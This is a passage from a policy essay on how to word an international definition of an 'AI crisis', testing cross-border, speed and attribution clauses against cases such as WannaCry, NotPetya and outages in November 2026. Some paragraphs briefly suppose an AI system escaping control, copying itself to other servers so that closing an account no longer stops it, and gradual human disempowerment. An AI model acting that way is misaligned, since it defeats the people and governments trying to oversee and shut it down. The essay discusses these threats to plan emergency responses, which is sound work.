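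- a duration of more than 24 hours, or more than two hours of downtime for a critical service;
- an impact in two or more member states;
- costs and losses above €100,000.

The other two thresholds concern data losses and damage to the firm's reputation, and a single media report is enough to meet the reputational one. Some break-ins that may lead to data losses also count as major without meeting any other threshold. Geographical spread can therefore count towards an incident being major, but it isn't required. If a Portuguese card processor fails for three hours and a fifth of its clients can't pay, the incident is major even if it affects only Portugal. The thresholds are low because the Commission wants supervisors to receive reports and prevent contagion between firms, and they would be far too low for deciding when to convene ministers.

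DORA has a separate test for which other countries need to know about a major incident. The incident is relevant to authorities in another member state if its root cause originated there, or if it has a significant impact there on clients, on branches of the firm, or on infrastructure and suppliers that other firms rely on. Identifying a foreign cause helps supervisors direct the report once the firm has classified the incident.

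Both European laws count only member states. The payments failure affects Portugal, Kenya and South Korea, but only Portugal is in the EU, so the failure would not pass the two-country test in either law unless it also affected another member state. An international clause has to count all countries.

### What the clause changes in the response

Once officials recognise that an event crosses borders, they need to know whom to tell. The nuclear convention requires each country to name a point of contact who is available at all times, and NIS2 requires each member state to have a single point of contact for cybersecurity. A Kenyan officer dealing with the payments failure would need a similar contact in Seoul who answers at night. Countries could add AI events to the duties of their existing cybersecurity contacts, as long as those contacts know how to reach the AI regulator.

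AI law does not yet have a trigger like the nuclear one. Gomez and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident contains no test of how far or how fast an incident could spread. If an incident has done little harm so far, a company does not have to report it just because it could soon reach other countries. A cross-border clause with the words "may cause" would give governments a reason to ask about such incidents sooner.

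Officials may also need evidence or action from abroad. The traditional route is mutual legal assistance, in which investigators formally ask another country to gather evidence for a criminal case. This often takes months, which can be acceptable for a prosecution but is too slow to stop a failure that is still spreading. NIS2 provides a more direct route by requiring supervisors in different member states to help each other with supervision and enforcement, particularly when a company provides services in several countries or keeps its systems outside the country it serves. The authority that receives the request acts under its own national law.

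This help matters because the affected country may have no authority over the company concerned. Under NIS2, only one member state has jurisdiction over a cloud provider, normally the one where the provider makes most of its decisions about managing cybersecurity risks in the EU. If the payment processors' cloud provider makes those decisions in Ireland, Portugal has to work through Irish officials even if the failing servers are in Lisbon. A provider with no establishment in the EU must appoint a representative there whom officials can contact. Kenya and South Korea cannot use either arrangement.

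The directive's list of such companies does not mention AI developers, who come under the AI Act instead. Outside the EU, a developer's position can be unclear. Tran describes a Southeast Asian company whose medical chatbot, built on a US company's open model, gives people inaccurate health information. The local company's liability is relatively clear, but the US developer's responsibility is legally unsettled. During a crisis, the local regulator could order the chatbot offline, but it might still need the US developer to explain whether the fault is in the model, and therefore in every other product built on it.

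The clause can't create any of these powers by itself, but with agreed measures attached, it would let an officer in Lisbon ask Ireland for help at once.

### When every AI service is cross-border

Critics can object that the clause excludes almost nothing. If a restaurant in Nairobi takes bookings through an assistant that uses an American model on Irish servers, a lost booking would count as a cross-border AI event. Tran argues that cross-border harms are built into AI supply chains and will become more frequent and severe as companies deploy their systems globally. If Tran is right, a test based on where people build and use AI will exclude less every year.

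The clause can exclude the restaurant case by ignoring cross-border use and requiring either cross-border harm or a need for containment abroad. It also needs a word like "significant", which both the nuclear convention and NIS2 have in some form. Without one, it could cover a faulty chatbot update that gives slightly wrong answers in a hundred countries within minutes but does trivial harm in each.

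Containment also needs a narrower meaning. Most countries have neither a leading AI developer nor a large cloud company, so nearly any fault in a major AI service would require someone to act abroad. Often the company will do so willingly. If a Kenyan regulator calls the developer and the developer withdraws a faulty update, Kenya has contained the problem without another government's help. The clause should apply only when the affected country needs a foreign government's help, perhaps because the company refuses to act or nobody can reach it.

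With this restriction, Kenya will still satisfy the clause more often than the United States will, because American officials can give orders to more of the companies involved. That difference seems fair, since Kenya needs more help.

These changes deal well with trivial faults and faults that companies fix themselves, but they do much less to narrow the set of serious events. If a service with users worldwide does significant harm, it will probably do so in at least two countries, which is enough to meet the clause. The objection holds for those cases, and drafters will have to rely on the speed condition to distinguish among them.

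Cross-border use can still help governments prepare. Gomez and colleagues describe how the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, identifies banks whose failure would threaten the whole financial system. It scores them on five equally weighted categories, including cross-border activity. Governments could make a similar list of AI developers and cloud providers and agree in advance whom to call at each. An officer would then know from the start that a fault at a listed company was likely to affect other countries.

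### A catastrophe in one country

A more troubling objection is that the clause can exclude an enormous disaster. Suppose a country builds its own AI system to manage its power grid, and nobody else uses it. One January the system fails and ten thousand people freeze to death. If the country can stop the failure alone, the event does not cross borders and so is not an AI crisis. Most people would find it absurd to exclude this disaster when a payments failure that kills nobody might qualify.

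The nuclear convention allows a similar result, and NIS2 avoids it by adding the test of national capacity. An AI definition can follow NIS2 by covering any event that a country cannot contain without foreign help. The objection then applies only to catastrophes that one country can stop by itself.

Governments can keep a separate national category for these events, with its own emergency powers and severity levels. China's emergency plan already lists AI security. A country with such a category doesn't need an international definition before it can send in the army or open shelters. This answers most of the objection. Calling the internationally defined event an "international AI crisis" also helps, because officials can then call the grid failure a national AI crisis without contradicting the international definition.

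A national category works less well if other countries use the same system, because they need to know at once that it may fail for them too. The words "may cause" in the clause would cover this situation, provided that the affected government tells those countries which system failed.

A government may prefer not to report an AI failure. In 1986, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union had acknowledged the accident. A failed AI system produces no fallout for other countries to detect, so a government that wanted to hide its mistakes could label the event national and say nothing. The International Health Regulations suggest a partial remedy, which is to require governments to report serious and unusual events even when they appear to be confined to one country. Such a report need not start any crisis measures. A determined government could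 still break the rule, but it could no longer claim that it had no duty to report.

The remaining case is a disaster that one country can stop, involving a system that no other country uses. Other governments should still offer aid, as they would after an earthquake. But they would gain little from a meeting of AI regulators, so the international definition should probably exclude this case.

### Recommended wording

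The clause could read:

An event crosses national borders if it has caused or may cause significant harm in two or more countries, or in one country that cannot contain it without a foreign government's help.

The payments failure meets this clause because it has already stopped people from paying in three countries. The hoax about a film star met the first draft because it reached forty countries, but it now fails unless it does significant harm. The Portuguese drug factory qualifies because of the sick patients abroad, and would qualify even without them if Portugal needed Irish officials to shut down the servers. The clause has no separate test for damage to something other countries depend on. Brazil's shortage counts instead as harm the event may cause in a second country.

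Drafters still have to decide what "significant" means. A fixed number of people affected is easier to apply, but it favours large countries, where a failure reaches it sooner. DORA has a similar problem with firms of different sizes, so it uses both a percentage of clients and an absolute number, and meeting either is enough. An international clause could likewise use both a percentage of a country's population and a fixed number of people.

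Drafters also have to decide how far ahead "may cause" extends. Brazil might not run out of the drug for six months, which leaves time for ordinary diplomacy, so a limit of a few days or weeks would reserve the clause for urgent cases. But a short limit could delay a warning Brazil would have wanted on the first day. A longer limit for warnings than for crisis measures would avoid this.

EU members already have ways to coordinate with one another, so if a failure affects only Portugal and Spain, they may not need to involve governments outside the EU. Drafters could treat the EU as one country under the clause, but Portugal would then lose an automatic route to help from outside the EU if the EU's arrangements proved too slow.

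Officials need to know how long to wait for a company to respond before asking its government to step in. An hour might be reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but much too long for a system that is still overheating factories.

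## Writing the speed clause

Most serious AI failures will probably cross borders, so drafters need the speed clause to separate events that one government can handle from those it can't. The draft's wording, "moves faster than any single authority can respond", combines two ideas: how fast harm grows and how far an authority's powers reach. The runaway trading system mentioned earlier is too fast even for a regulator with every power it needs. The faulty diagnostic model isn't fast, but the health ministry can't give orders to its foreign developer. Gomez and colleagues call the first problem a temporal mismatch and the second an enforcement mismatch, though they treat speed as part of their cross-border test rather than as a separate criterion.

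*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members dealing with cyberattacks by criminals who used a fictional AI model. One of the main topics was when the pace and scale of the attacks amounted to a national crisis. Without agreed triggers, the participants spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it.

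### The response-time test

An event meets the speed clause when harm will reach a chosen level before an authority can detect the event, diagnose it, authorise a measure and carry it out. The authority only needs to diagnose the event well enough to choose a sensible measure. For example, a central bank can move payments to a backup without knowing why the main system failed.

An authority's response time is the time it needs to take the fastest measure that would work. A measure it has no power to take counts as infinitely slow. If a Kenyan regulator can't order a Canadian developer to withdraw an update, more time or better staff won't change that. But the regulator may have other options, such as telling Kenyan banks to disconnect from the service.

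Here is an example with invented numbers. A fault spreads from one AI system to the next, starting with 10 systems and doubling every 20 minutes. The authorities have agreed that 100,000 affected systems would be serious. That is a ten-thousandfold increase, which takes about 13.3 doublings, or 4.4 hours. The general formula is:

time until harm reaches the level = doubling time × log₂(level ÷ starting number)

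The authority needs 14 hours to respond: 2 to detect the fault, 6 to diagnose it, 4 to authorise a measure and 2 to carry it out. The fault has reached 640 systems by the time the authority detects it. The number passes 100,000 during the diagnosis, and the authority finishes carrying out the measure almost ten hours too late.

If the fault instead doubles every two hours and everything else stays the same, harm reaches the level after about 26.6 hours. The authority then has more than 12 hours to spare, so the event no longer meets the clause. To meet it, the fault would have to double in less than about 63 minutes.

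A mistake about the doubling time is much more serious than a mistake about the other numbers. Raising the level of harm tenfold, to a million systems, gives the authority only another 66 minutes. Even if it could authorise the measure instantly, it would still need 10 hours. So for faults that spread like this one, drafters can disagree quite a lot about the level of harm without changing many results.

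An officer can estimate the doubling time from two counts. If 40 systems had failed by nine o'clock and 320 by ten, the number doubled every 20 minutes on average. But the counts depend on how quickly people report problems. On the first day of the WannaCry ransomware attack in 2017, health officials in England identified 37 infected trusts, the bodies that run hospitals. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), the total later rose to at least 80 trusts infected or disrupted, although the ransomware had stopped locking devices on the first evening. An officer who relied on those reports would have thought the attack was still spreading.

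The formula also works only in the early stages. After 14 hours it gives 44 trillion affected systems, far more than exist, so a real fault would slow down before then as it ran out of systems to reach.

A fault that arrives everywhere at once, like the CrowdStrike update, doesn't fit the formula. If drafters set the level as a number of affected systems, such a fault passes it immediately, even if engineers can fix it in ten minutes. It would be better to count harm, such as injuries or hours in which people can't pay, because harm keeps growing until someone fixes the fault.

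### Whose response time counts

"Any single authority" is ambiguous in the same way as Truby's "any single country". Read strictly, it means that no authority anywhere could respond in time, but it could also mean only that the authorities in an affected country could not.

Suppose the fault is in a model that runs only on its developer's servers. The developer's home government could order a shutdown within an hour, but the governments of Portugal, Kenya and South Korea, where the damage is, could not. This is not a crisis under the strict reading, because one government can stop the fault with more than three hours to spare, but it is a crisis in all three countries under the looser reading.

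The strict reading avoids convening ministers from a dozen countries when one phone call would end the event. But it would also deny the affected countries a crisis procedure whenever another government could help them, whether or not it intended to. The home government may not know that anything is wrong when all the failures are abroad, and it may also be reluctant to act. In the exercises that Shamir and colleagues describe, the state had publicly backed and funded the developer of the problematic model, so acting against the company meant admitting a governance failure and damaging a strategic asset.

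The looser reading therefore suits a definition meant to bring help. It gives Kenya a reason to call the home government in the first hour, and if that government shuts the model down, the crisis may be over by midday. To avoid needless declarations, Kenya could also take into account any measure the home government has already promised. If Canadian officials say at 9:10 that the model will be shut down by 10:00, and that is soon enough, Kenya does not need to declare a crisis.

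In the second half of each exercise, the organisers introduced a rival model with equivalent capabilities, few safety constraints and open weights, so anyone could download and run it. The government lost the leverage it had over the first model. Once copies of such a model are circulating, even the home government can't order them all shut down, so both readings give the same answer unless somebody has another way to limit the harm.

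Drafters also have to decide whether "authority" means an agency or a whole government. Gomez and colleagues point out that an incident involving financial markets, telecommunications and online platforms can fall between several regulators even within one country. For an international definition, it makes sense to treat the national government as one authority, since it can resolve that problem itself. Its response time should include the time its agencies take to work out who is in charge.

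### How fast real events have moved

Specialists measure speed in several ways. Epidemiologists use doubling time, which is how long the number of cases takes to double. Cybersecurity specialists use breakout time, which is how long an attacker who has got into one computer takes to move into the wider network. Defenders have that long to contain an intrusion before it spreads.

Mean time to detect and mean time to respond measure the defenders' speed instead. Because they are averages over past incidents, they can make defenders look faster than they would be in a crisis. The detection average leaves out intrusions that nobody has found, and a team's record on ordinary incidents is a poor guide to how it would do in the worst one. A realistic exercise would probably give a better estimate for the response-time test.

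WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries in one day, Friday 12 May 2017. According to the National Audit Office, which examines public spending in the UK, the attack on the English health service began in the morning. NHS England, which led the response, declared a major incident at 4 pm and activated its emergency plans at 6:45 pm. Officials had only just begun to coordinate the response that evening when a cybersecurity researcher with no official powers bought a domain name that acted as a kill switch, which stopped the ransomware from locking more devices.

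Much of the delay was organisational. The health department had a plan for cyberattacks but had never tested it locally, so it was unclear who should lead. Hospitals reported the attack to various organisations, including the local police. Many were infected or had shut down their email as a precaution, so they couldn't email the national bodies. At least 46 trusts were disrupted without being locked out of their devices. Some had shut down systems on their own initiative because central advice came too late.

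Limited powers were also a problem. NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, had inspected the cybersecurity of 88 of the 236 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. It could warn trusts but not force them to fix anything. Internationally, Wilkinson and colleagues found that no institution had jurisdiction or a mechanism ready. Governments only later formally attributed the attack to a group linked to North Korea.

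WannaCry would meet the speed clause at any sensible threshold for harm. Five English hospital trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere, and the health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The researcher's success doesn't change this, because no officer at 4 pm could have counted on it.

NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine in June 2017, was much faster. Its victims included the shipping company Maersk, headquartered in Copenhagen (WIRED, *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History*, 2018). According to the security vendor HYPR, the program took down a large Ukrainian bank's network in 45 seconds and fully infected part of a transit hub in 16 seconds. Vendors have reasons to make threats sound dramatic, but no government could have completed the four steps even in ten minutes. Gomez and colleagues put the global damage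 at more than $10 billion and conclude that defenders had no time to detect the attack. A declaration could have helped with recovery, but only protections already in place could have limited the first wave.

In the SolarWinds attack, hackers inserted malicious code into updates for widely used network software. They kept their access for about 14 months before anyone discovered them, and the compromised updates reached roughly 18,000 organisations. The attack was slow, but it still outpaced the authorities, because response time includes the time it takes to detect an attack. A historian could therefore say that SolarWinds met the speed clause.

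On the day an attack is discovered, an officer has to judge how much more harm the attackers can do before officials shut them out. The clause should cover only harm that is still to come. Otherwise, officers will declare crises over damage that nobody can now prevent.

None of these three attacks depended on AI. AI could make some events faster still, and the best-developed argument for this concerns finance. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, model traders who must decide whether to run, for example by selling their assets, or to stay. A crisis occurs if the share who run exceeds the system's resilience. AI traders always get out in time, while human traders manage it only with some probability *p*. If *μ* is the share of traders that are AI, *c* is the cost of staying and *b* is the payoff if no crisis occurs, the resilience below which everyone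 runs is:

(c ÷ b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

If the cost is half the payoff and humans get out 60 percent of the time, the threshold is 0.30 with only human traders and 0.40 when half the traders are AI. A market with a resilience of 0.35 would therefore survive in the first case and collapse in the second. Fast traders make a run more likely because they give everyone else more reason to leave early.

Danielsson and Uthemann also argue that crises which once took days or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours. This is a judgement about markets rather than a result of their model, whose equations don't measure time in minutes or hours. The Flash Crash of 2010 lends it some support, since automated trading strategies reacted to one another and briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value within 15 minutes.

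### How fast the news travels

Authorities can't respond to an event they haven't heard about, and the law gives AI companies a lot of time to report one. The deadlines below come from Gomez and colleagues and are current as of April 2026.

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a public safety or law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The EU's code of practice gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and its other deadlines are no shorter than those in the AI Act. The Act's shortest deadline is 48 hours, for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. NIS2 requires an early warning within 24 hours.

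Public monitors are too slow to be a substitute. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which works from news articles, processes an event one to four days after first registering it. Most entries in the AI Incident Database appear weeks or months after the incident.

| Event or report | Time |
|---|---|
| NotPetya takes down one bank's network | 45 seconds |
| The Flash Crash erases nearly $1 trillion | 15 minutes |
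| The invented fault reaches 100,000 systems | 4.4 hours |
| WannaCry infects over 200,000 computers | Within a day |
| SB 53 report, imminent danger to life | Up to 24 hours |
| NIS2 early warning | Up to 24 hours |
| AI Act report, critical infrastructure | Up to 48 hours |
| OECD monitor processes an event | 1 to 4 days |
| EU code report, cybersecurity breach | Up to 5 days |
| SB 53 report, other critical safety incidents | Up to 15 days |
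| AI Incident Database adds an entry | Weeks or months |

The comparison is a little unfair to legislators. The deadlines are upper limits, and a company in serious trouble may well call sooner. The reports are mainly for oversight, and 15 days can be reasonable for that. But a government that relied on them to detect a fast event would often have no time left to respond.

The later steps may be slow too. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) listed 65 things a government might need to do in an AI crisis and began to rate whether it could do each one within the timescale of various scenarios. They judged that in the vast majority of cases it would need to prepare beforehand. Governments looked least able to respond in time to loss of control and to scenarios in which someone uses AI to concentrate power. For cyberattacks and biological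 threats, they could sometimes rely on existing institutions.

This evidence is thin because the team had rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. The team itself describes the results as tentative. Still, its work is one of the few attempts to compare response times with AI scenarios.

When an event is too fast for deliberation, governments can make some decisions in advance. Stock markets already do this with circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move too far. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes similar devices for accidental losses of control, such as when AI agents interact too quickly for people to supervise. Automatic kill switches and emergency limits on computing power would take effect first, and people would review them afterwards. Danielsson and Uthemann likewise want financial authorities to set up automated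 crisis facilities.

These devices shorten response time so much that some events would no longer meet the speed clause. That is a good outcome, and drafters should expect the set of qualifying events to change as governments prepare. Using the devices also requires someone to decide beforehand which emergency powers a machine may trigger.

### Grave harms that are slow

The main objection to a speed clause is that slow harms can be just as grave. *Understanding the Creeping Crisis* (2021), edited by the crisis researchers Arjen Boin, Magnus Ekengren and Mark Rhinard, uses "creeping crisis" for one kind of slow harm, a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that develops over a long time. Smaller events give warning of it, public attention comes and goes, and the authorities never fully deal with it.

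A chapter in that book treats WannaCry itself as a creeping crisis, with good reason. The attack took one day, but the weakness it exploited had built up over years. British officials wrote to hospital trusts in 2014 about replacing outdated software. Microsoft released a patch for the vulnerability in March 2017, and NHS Digital sent critical alerts in March and April. A speed clause would have applied on 12 May, when little could be done except limit the damage.

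In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a slow harm they call gradual disempowerment. They argue that people could lose control of their future without any sudden takeover. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human work and participation. As AI systems replace people in more roles, that dependence weakens, and people lose influence over these institutions. Each step may look sensible, but the result could be permanent. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, this could matter more than every payments failure in history, but a duty officer would not have grounds to make an emergency call on any particular day.

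A definition for emergency response doesn't need to cover every grave harm. Asbestos has killed a great many people, but the rules for calling out the fire brigade have no reason to mention it. The measures attached to a crisis declaration are urgent and temporary. Shutting down a model for a week would do nothing about a decades-long decline in people's influence, and keeping emergency measures in place for decades would be dangerous in itself.

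Gruetzemacher's framework recommends circuit breakers for all accidental losses of control, a group that includes both runaway interactions between AI agents and gradual disempowerment. But a circuit breaker trips only on a sudden change, and gradual dependence on AI may never produce one.

The reply is right about emergency measures, but it depends on somebody else dealing with the slow harms. Governments eventually restricted asbestos through ordinary regulation. It is much less clear who is responsible for gradual disempowerment, and a well-funded crisis system could draw attention away from it. Smaller cumulative harms can also be overlooked. Gomez and colleagues found that rules which assess incidents one at a time tend to miss large-scale manipulation and psychological harm, because the damage appears only when the cases are added up.

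Financial regulators have a partial remedy in DORA, which requires firms to check every month for related incidents. Small incidents with the same apparent cause count as one major incident if together they pass the thresholds within six months. An international AI body could use a similar rule to warn governments without triggering emergency powers. The rule would work better for repeated failures of one model than for gradual disempowerment, which is a standing condition with no separate incidents to count.

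The reply has a second weakness. The response-time test compares the speed of a harm with the speed of an authority's response, so even a slow harm can meet it if the authority is slower. Suppose a country's dependence on AI will become irreversible in four years, and its parliament needs five years to pass and enforce a law that would prevent this. Read literally, the speed clause covers this harm. It also covers the faulty diagnostic model, because the health ministry has no power over the developer and its response time is therefore infinite.

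### Adding a time limit

Drafters who want the clause to cover only emergencies have to say so, and the simplest way is a time limit. With a limit of seven days, the clause becomes:

An event moves faster than any single authority can respond if it is likely to do further significant harm in an affected country within the next seven days, before that country's government, acting alone and within its own powers, could prevent it.

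The seven-day limit is a judgement. It is easily long enough to cover an attack like WannaCry, but too short for governments to complete most legal requests to each other. A one-day limit would exclude a fault that takes three days to reach hospitals in a country with no power to stop it, while a three-month limit would include many problems that diplomats can handle in the usual way.

Gradual disempowerment now falls outside the clause because its harm, however grave, is spread over years. The diagnostic model also falls outside it, unless its errors are likely to do significant harm in the coming week. If they are, the ministry's lack of power over the developer is a good reason to call for help at once, even though the fault is months old.

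Whether the speed clause covers the payments failure depends on the backups. If Portugal's central bank can switch the processors to working backups in twenty minutes, the clause doesn't apply in Portugal. But if Kenya's processors have no backups, and its government has no power over the cloud provider or the AI developer, the clause applies because of Kenya, even if Portugal recovers quickly.

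## Writing the attribution clause

The draft's remaining condition is that the event "has an uncertain cause or author". To repair it, drafters first need to separate the three questions that attribution covers, because different people hold the answers and officials need them at different times.

### What each answer is for

Officials need to know whether AI was involved before they can decide whether to call the AI regulator and the developer. In the payments failure, the processors can probably find out within hours. Their logs record which component declined each payment, and engineers can rerun the same payments with the fraud model switched off. If the payments clear, the model was blocking them. It is harder to tell whether an attacker used AI, because malicious code often looks the same whether a person or a model wrote it. The best evidence may be in the attacker's account at an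 AI company, which might not know to look until someone asks.

Once officials suspect an AI system, they need to know which version it is and who is running it. The developer can then withdraw an update, a cloud provider can close an account, and someone can warn other users of the same version. Most of the evidence is in the developer's and cloud provider's deployment logs and customer records, which they may be reluctant to share. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that AI developers have commercial reasons to withhold information about what their systems can do, and security reasons not to disclose vulnerabilities. Few outsiders, apart from a handful of AI security institutes, can check what a developer tells them.

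Sometimes no developer has any evidence. Gomez and colleagues describe a propaganda campaign linked to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, that produced no signal in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors detected it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer also leaves no record with the model's developer. The AI Incident Database lists the developers of many deepfakes as unknown.

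Responsibility usually takes the longest to settle. The event could be an accident, deliberate misuse, a loss of control or the act of a state. Telling these apart often requires evidence of what people intended, such as messages and payments, which police and intelligence agencies collect and tend to keep secret. Courts and foreign ministries need the answer before they punish anyone, but responders mostly need to know only whether anybody is directing the system. If a criminal is misusing a model through an ordinary account, the developer can close the account. If the model is acting on its own and has copied itself to other servers, closing the account will achieve little, and responders have to find the copies.

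Technical attribution connects an attack to particular computers, tools and people. Accusing a state takes the further legal step of connecting those people to its government. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for what its own agencies do, and for what private people do on its instructions or under its direction or control. The conduct must also break one of the state's international obligations.

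The standard for control is high. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had armed, trained and financed the contra rebels in Nicaragua. It still did not attribute the contras' abuses to the United States, because the evidence did not show that the United States had effective control of those operations. A server in a country's capital is much weaker evidence of control than that support was. A government that retaliates against the wrong state may itself break the law.

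The researcher who stopped WannaCry on its first day did not need to know who was behind it. The US and British governments publicly blamed North Korea seven months later, in December 2017, and US prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer in September 2018.

### When uncertainty is required

A definition that requires uncertain attribution excludes any catastrophe with a known AI cause, such as an AI attack that a hostile government openly claims responsibility for or a superintelligent system that escapes in full view.

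The condition also means that a crisis ends when someone identifies its cause. Suppose that at noon on the day of the payments failure, the fraud model's developer confirms that the model's overnight update caused it. Payments are still failing in three countries, and the backups run the same model. Under the draft, the crisis would be over and any emergency powers would lapse, even though officials had just learned how to use them.

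This creates bad incentives. A minister who wants to keep emergency powers has a reason to leave the cause unexplained, and an attacker can end the emergency measures by confessing. The one benefit is that a developer might admit responsibility quickly to escape an emergency order.

A better argument for keeping the condition is that uncertainty about the cause is a large part of why responses to these events are hard to coordinate. People who know that a particular company's update is at fault also know whom to call. But knowing the cause is not always enough to stop the event. Officials could identify an escaped system within minutes and still need thirty governments to help shut it down. And when knowing the cause does make an event easy to stop, the speed clause will usually exclude it anyway, because a government can act in time.

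### Allowing uncertainty instead

The repair is to allow uncertainty without requiring it, as Truby's definition does. The clause could read:

An event has an AI role if there is specific evidence that an AI system may have caused it or may be making it worse. The event qualifies whether or not anyone has identified the system, its operator or the person responsible.

Evidence is specific if it connects a particular AI system, or a particular kind of system, to the failure. For example, the affected companies might share a model, or the failures might stop when engineers switch it off. A popular rumour wouldn't count, and neither would the fact that a company uses AI somewhere, since nearly every company soon will. The payments failure qualifies in the first hour because two of the processors share a fraud model and its developer updated it overnight.

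Suspicion should also expire unless an officer renews it every 24 hours, citing whatever evidence has come in. Otherwise, a hunch on Monday could keep emergency powers in force until Friday.

The cross-border and speed clauses narrow the set of events that count as an AI crisis. The repaired attribution clause mainly stops officials from ruling an event out too early, though it still excludes storms, earthquakes and software faults with no sign of AI involvement.

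### How much suspicion justifies a measure

An event can satisfy the clause without giving officials a good reason to switch anything off. They can compare the cost of each measure with the losses it would avert.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suspending the fraud model would cost $40 million, mostly in fraud that it would otherwise have caught. It would avert $500 million in losses if the model is the cause of the payments failure, and nothing if it isn't. If *p* is the probability that the model is the cause, acting pays on average when:

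p × 500 > 40

That means *p* has to be above 40 ÷ 500, or 8 percent. At 20 percent, officials would spend $40 million to avert an expected $100 million in losses. At 5 percent, they would avert an expected $25 million, so they should leave the model on.

Duty officers cannot tell a 7 percent probability from a 9 percent one, but they can use the fact that the threshold is far below 50 percent. Officials who wait until AI is the most likely explanation will often wait too long. The threshold rises if the measure is unreliable, to 16 percent for one that works only half the time.

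Officials sometimes do better to run a test before suspending the model. Suppose the model does $50 million of damage an hour if it is the cause, and a two-hour test would show whether it is. At a probability of 20 percent, suspending it now is worth an expected $60 million. Waiting for the test is worth 0.2 × (400 − 40), or $72 million, because officials pay for the suspension only if it is needed. If the test took four hours, waiting would be worth only $52 million, so they should suspend the model at once. They should also do so if the probability were 50 percent, even with the two-hour test.

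Officials can be much less sure that AI is to blame when a measure would help whatever the cause. If a $40 million measure would avert $500 million in losses when AI is to blame and $30 million when it isn't, the threshold falls to about 2 percent. If it would avert more than $40 million either way, it is worth taking at any probability. Officials should therefore start with steps like moving payments to a system that shares neither the fraud model nor the cloud provider. They should also preserve the logs, which costs little and helps answer later questions.

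A rule like this produces many false alarms. If officials suspended models ten times, each time with a 10 percent chance of being right, they would expect to be wrong nine times. They would spend $400 million to avert $500 million in losses, which still looks worthwhile. But companies that have been through nine pointless suspensions will probably fight the tenth, and the public may ignore it. Officials should weigh that loss of trust before suspending a model, along with losses to the developer's customers in other countries, which they might be tempted to overlook. Even a slim suspicion justifies calling the developer to ask what changed overnight, because a call costs almost nothing.

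### The outages of November 2026

American officials had to deal with this kind of suspicion in November 2026, when a run of outages hit companies and government agencies within a week. The table follows *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press story by Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), with some details from ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026).

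| Date | What failed | Explanation from the operator or officials |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft 365, including Outlook and Teams, worldwide | A hidden defect in a network fix from the summer |
| 13 November | Air traffic control communications, grounding US flights for more than four hours | A router installation in Arkansas |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase transactions, with delays at other banks | A software bug |
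| 16 November | United Airlines crew applications | A "technology issue" |
| 17 November | Apple services, including the App Store | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott's website and app sign-ins | A technical issue |
| 17 November | A classified internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Maintenance and patching |

Many people suspected AI, even though the government and most of the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them.

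Under the attribution clause, officials would have had no reason to treat Microsoft's outage on 11 November (12 November in some reports) as an AI event. Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, went down along with email, but that did not suggest that Copilot was the cause. An official could reasonably have asked Microsoft whether an AI agent had changed anything. Microsoft later said that the outage did not stem from AI or agents.

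The cause was less clear on Friday the 13th. Sabin (2026) reported in *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages* that when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights, people quickly blamed an AI tool the agency was rolling out. The rumour was worth checking, because a new AI tool connected to the failing network would have been specific evidence. One question to the FAA's engineers could have established whether it was connected. Officials were more worried about hackers. Ma (2026) reported in *Transportation secretary still hasn't rule out a cyberattack hit the FAA* that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said that evening that it didn't look like a cyberattack, but that "there's nothing certain right now".

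The FAA stopped flights before it was certain of the cause. On its *Nationwide Ground Stop* page, it explains that it did so "out of an abundance of caution". Keeping planes on the ground while radar is unreliable makes sense whether the cause is a hacker, an AI tool or a router.

Over the weekend, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that officials suspected the router or its installation but did not know the root cause. A second router, installed weeks earlier in Amarillo, Texas, had started flooding the network at the same time as the one in Arkansas, and nobody yet knew why. The ground stop therefore met the draft's condition of an uncertain cause all weekend, and arguably until 1 December, when the FAA's administrator gave Congress a detailed explanation, long after flights had returned to normal. It would not have met the repaired clause, because nothing officials had disclosed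 about the routers suggested that AI was involved.

Monday the 16th is the hardest day to judge. That night Mullin told Fox News, "I believe that it's the SI", meaning superintelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Lichtenberg (2026) explained in *Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* that Mullin was passing on a theory from an unnamed contact in the technology industry, that programs which write and fix their own code could overwhelm systems that can't keep up. The theory did not identify any such program at Chase or United, so it would not have met the clause's standard of credible suspicion, even though a cabinet member repeated it.

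But it did suggest a good question for Chase: had an AI agent written or installed the software that the bank released earlier that Monday? An FBI official traced the bank's trouble to that release. If Chase had said yes, the clause would have covered the outage, at least until engineers ruled the agent out.

Mullin also said in the interview, "with 98% certainty, we're not seeing a cyber attack". Taken literally, this leaves a 2 percent chance of an attack. That is too low to justify the measure in the earlier example, which costs $40 million and averts $500 million. If the same measure averted $5 billion, the threshold would be 0.8 percent, and a 2 percent chance would be more than enough to justify it.

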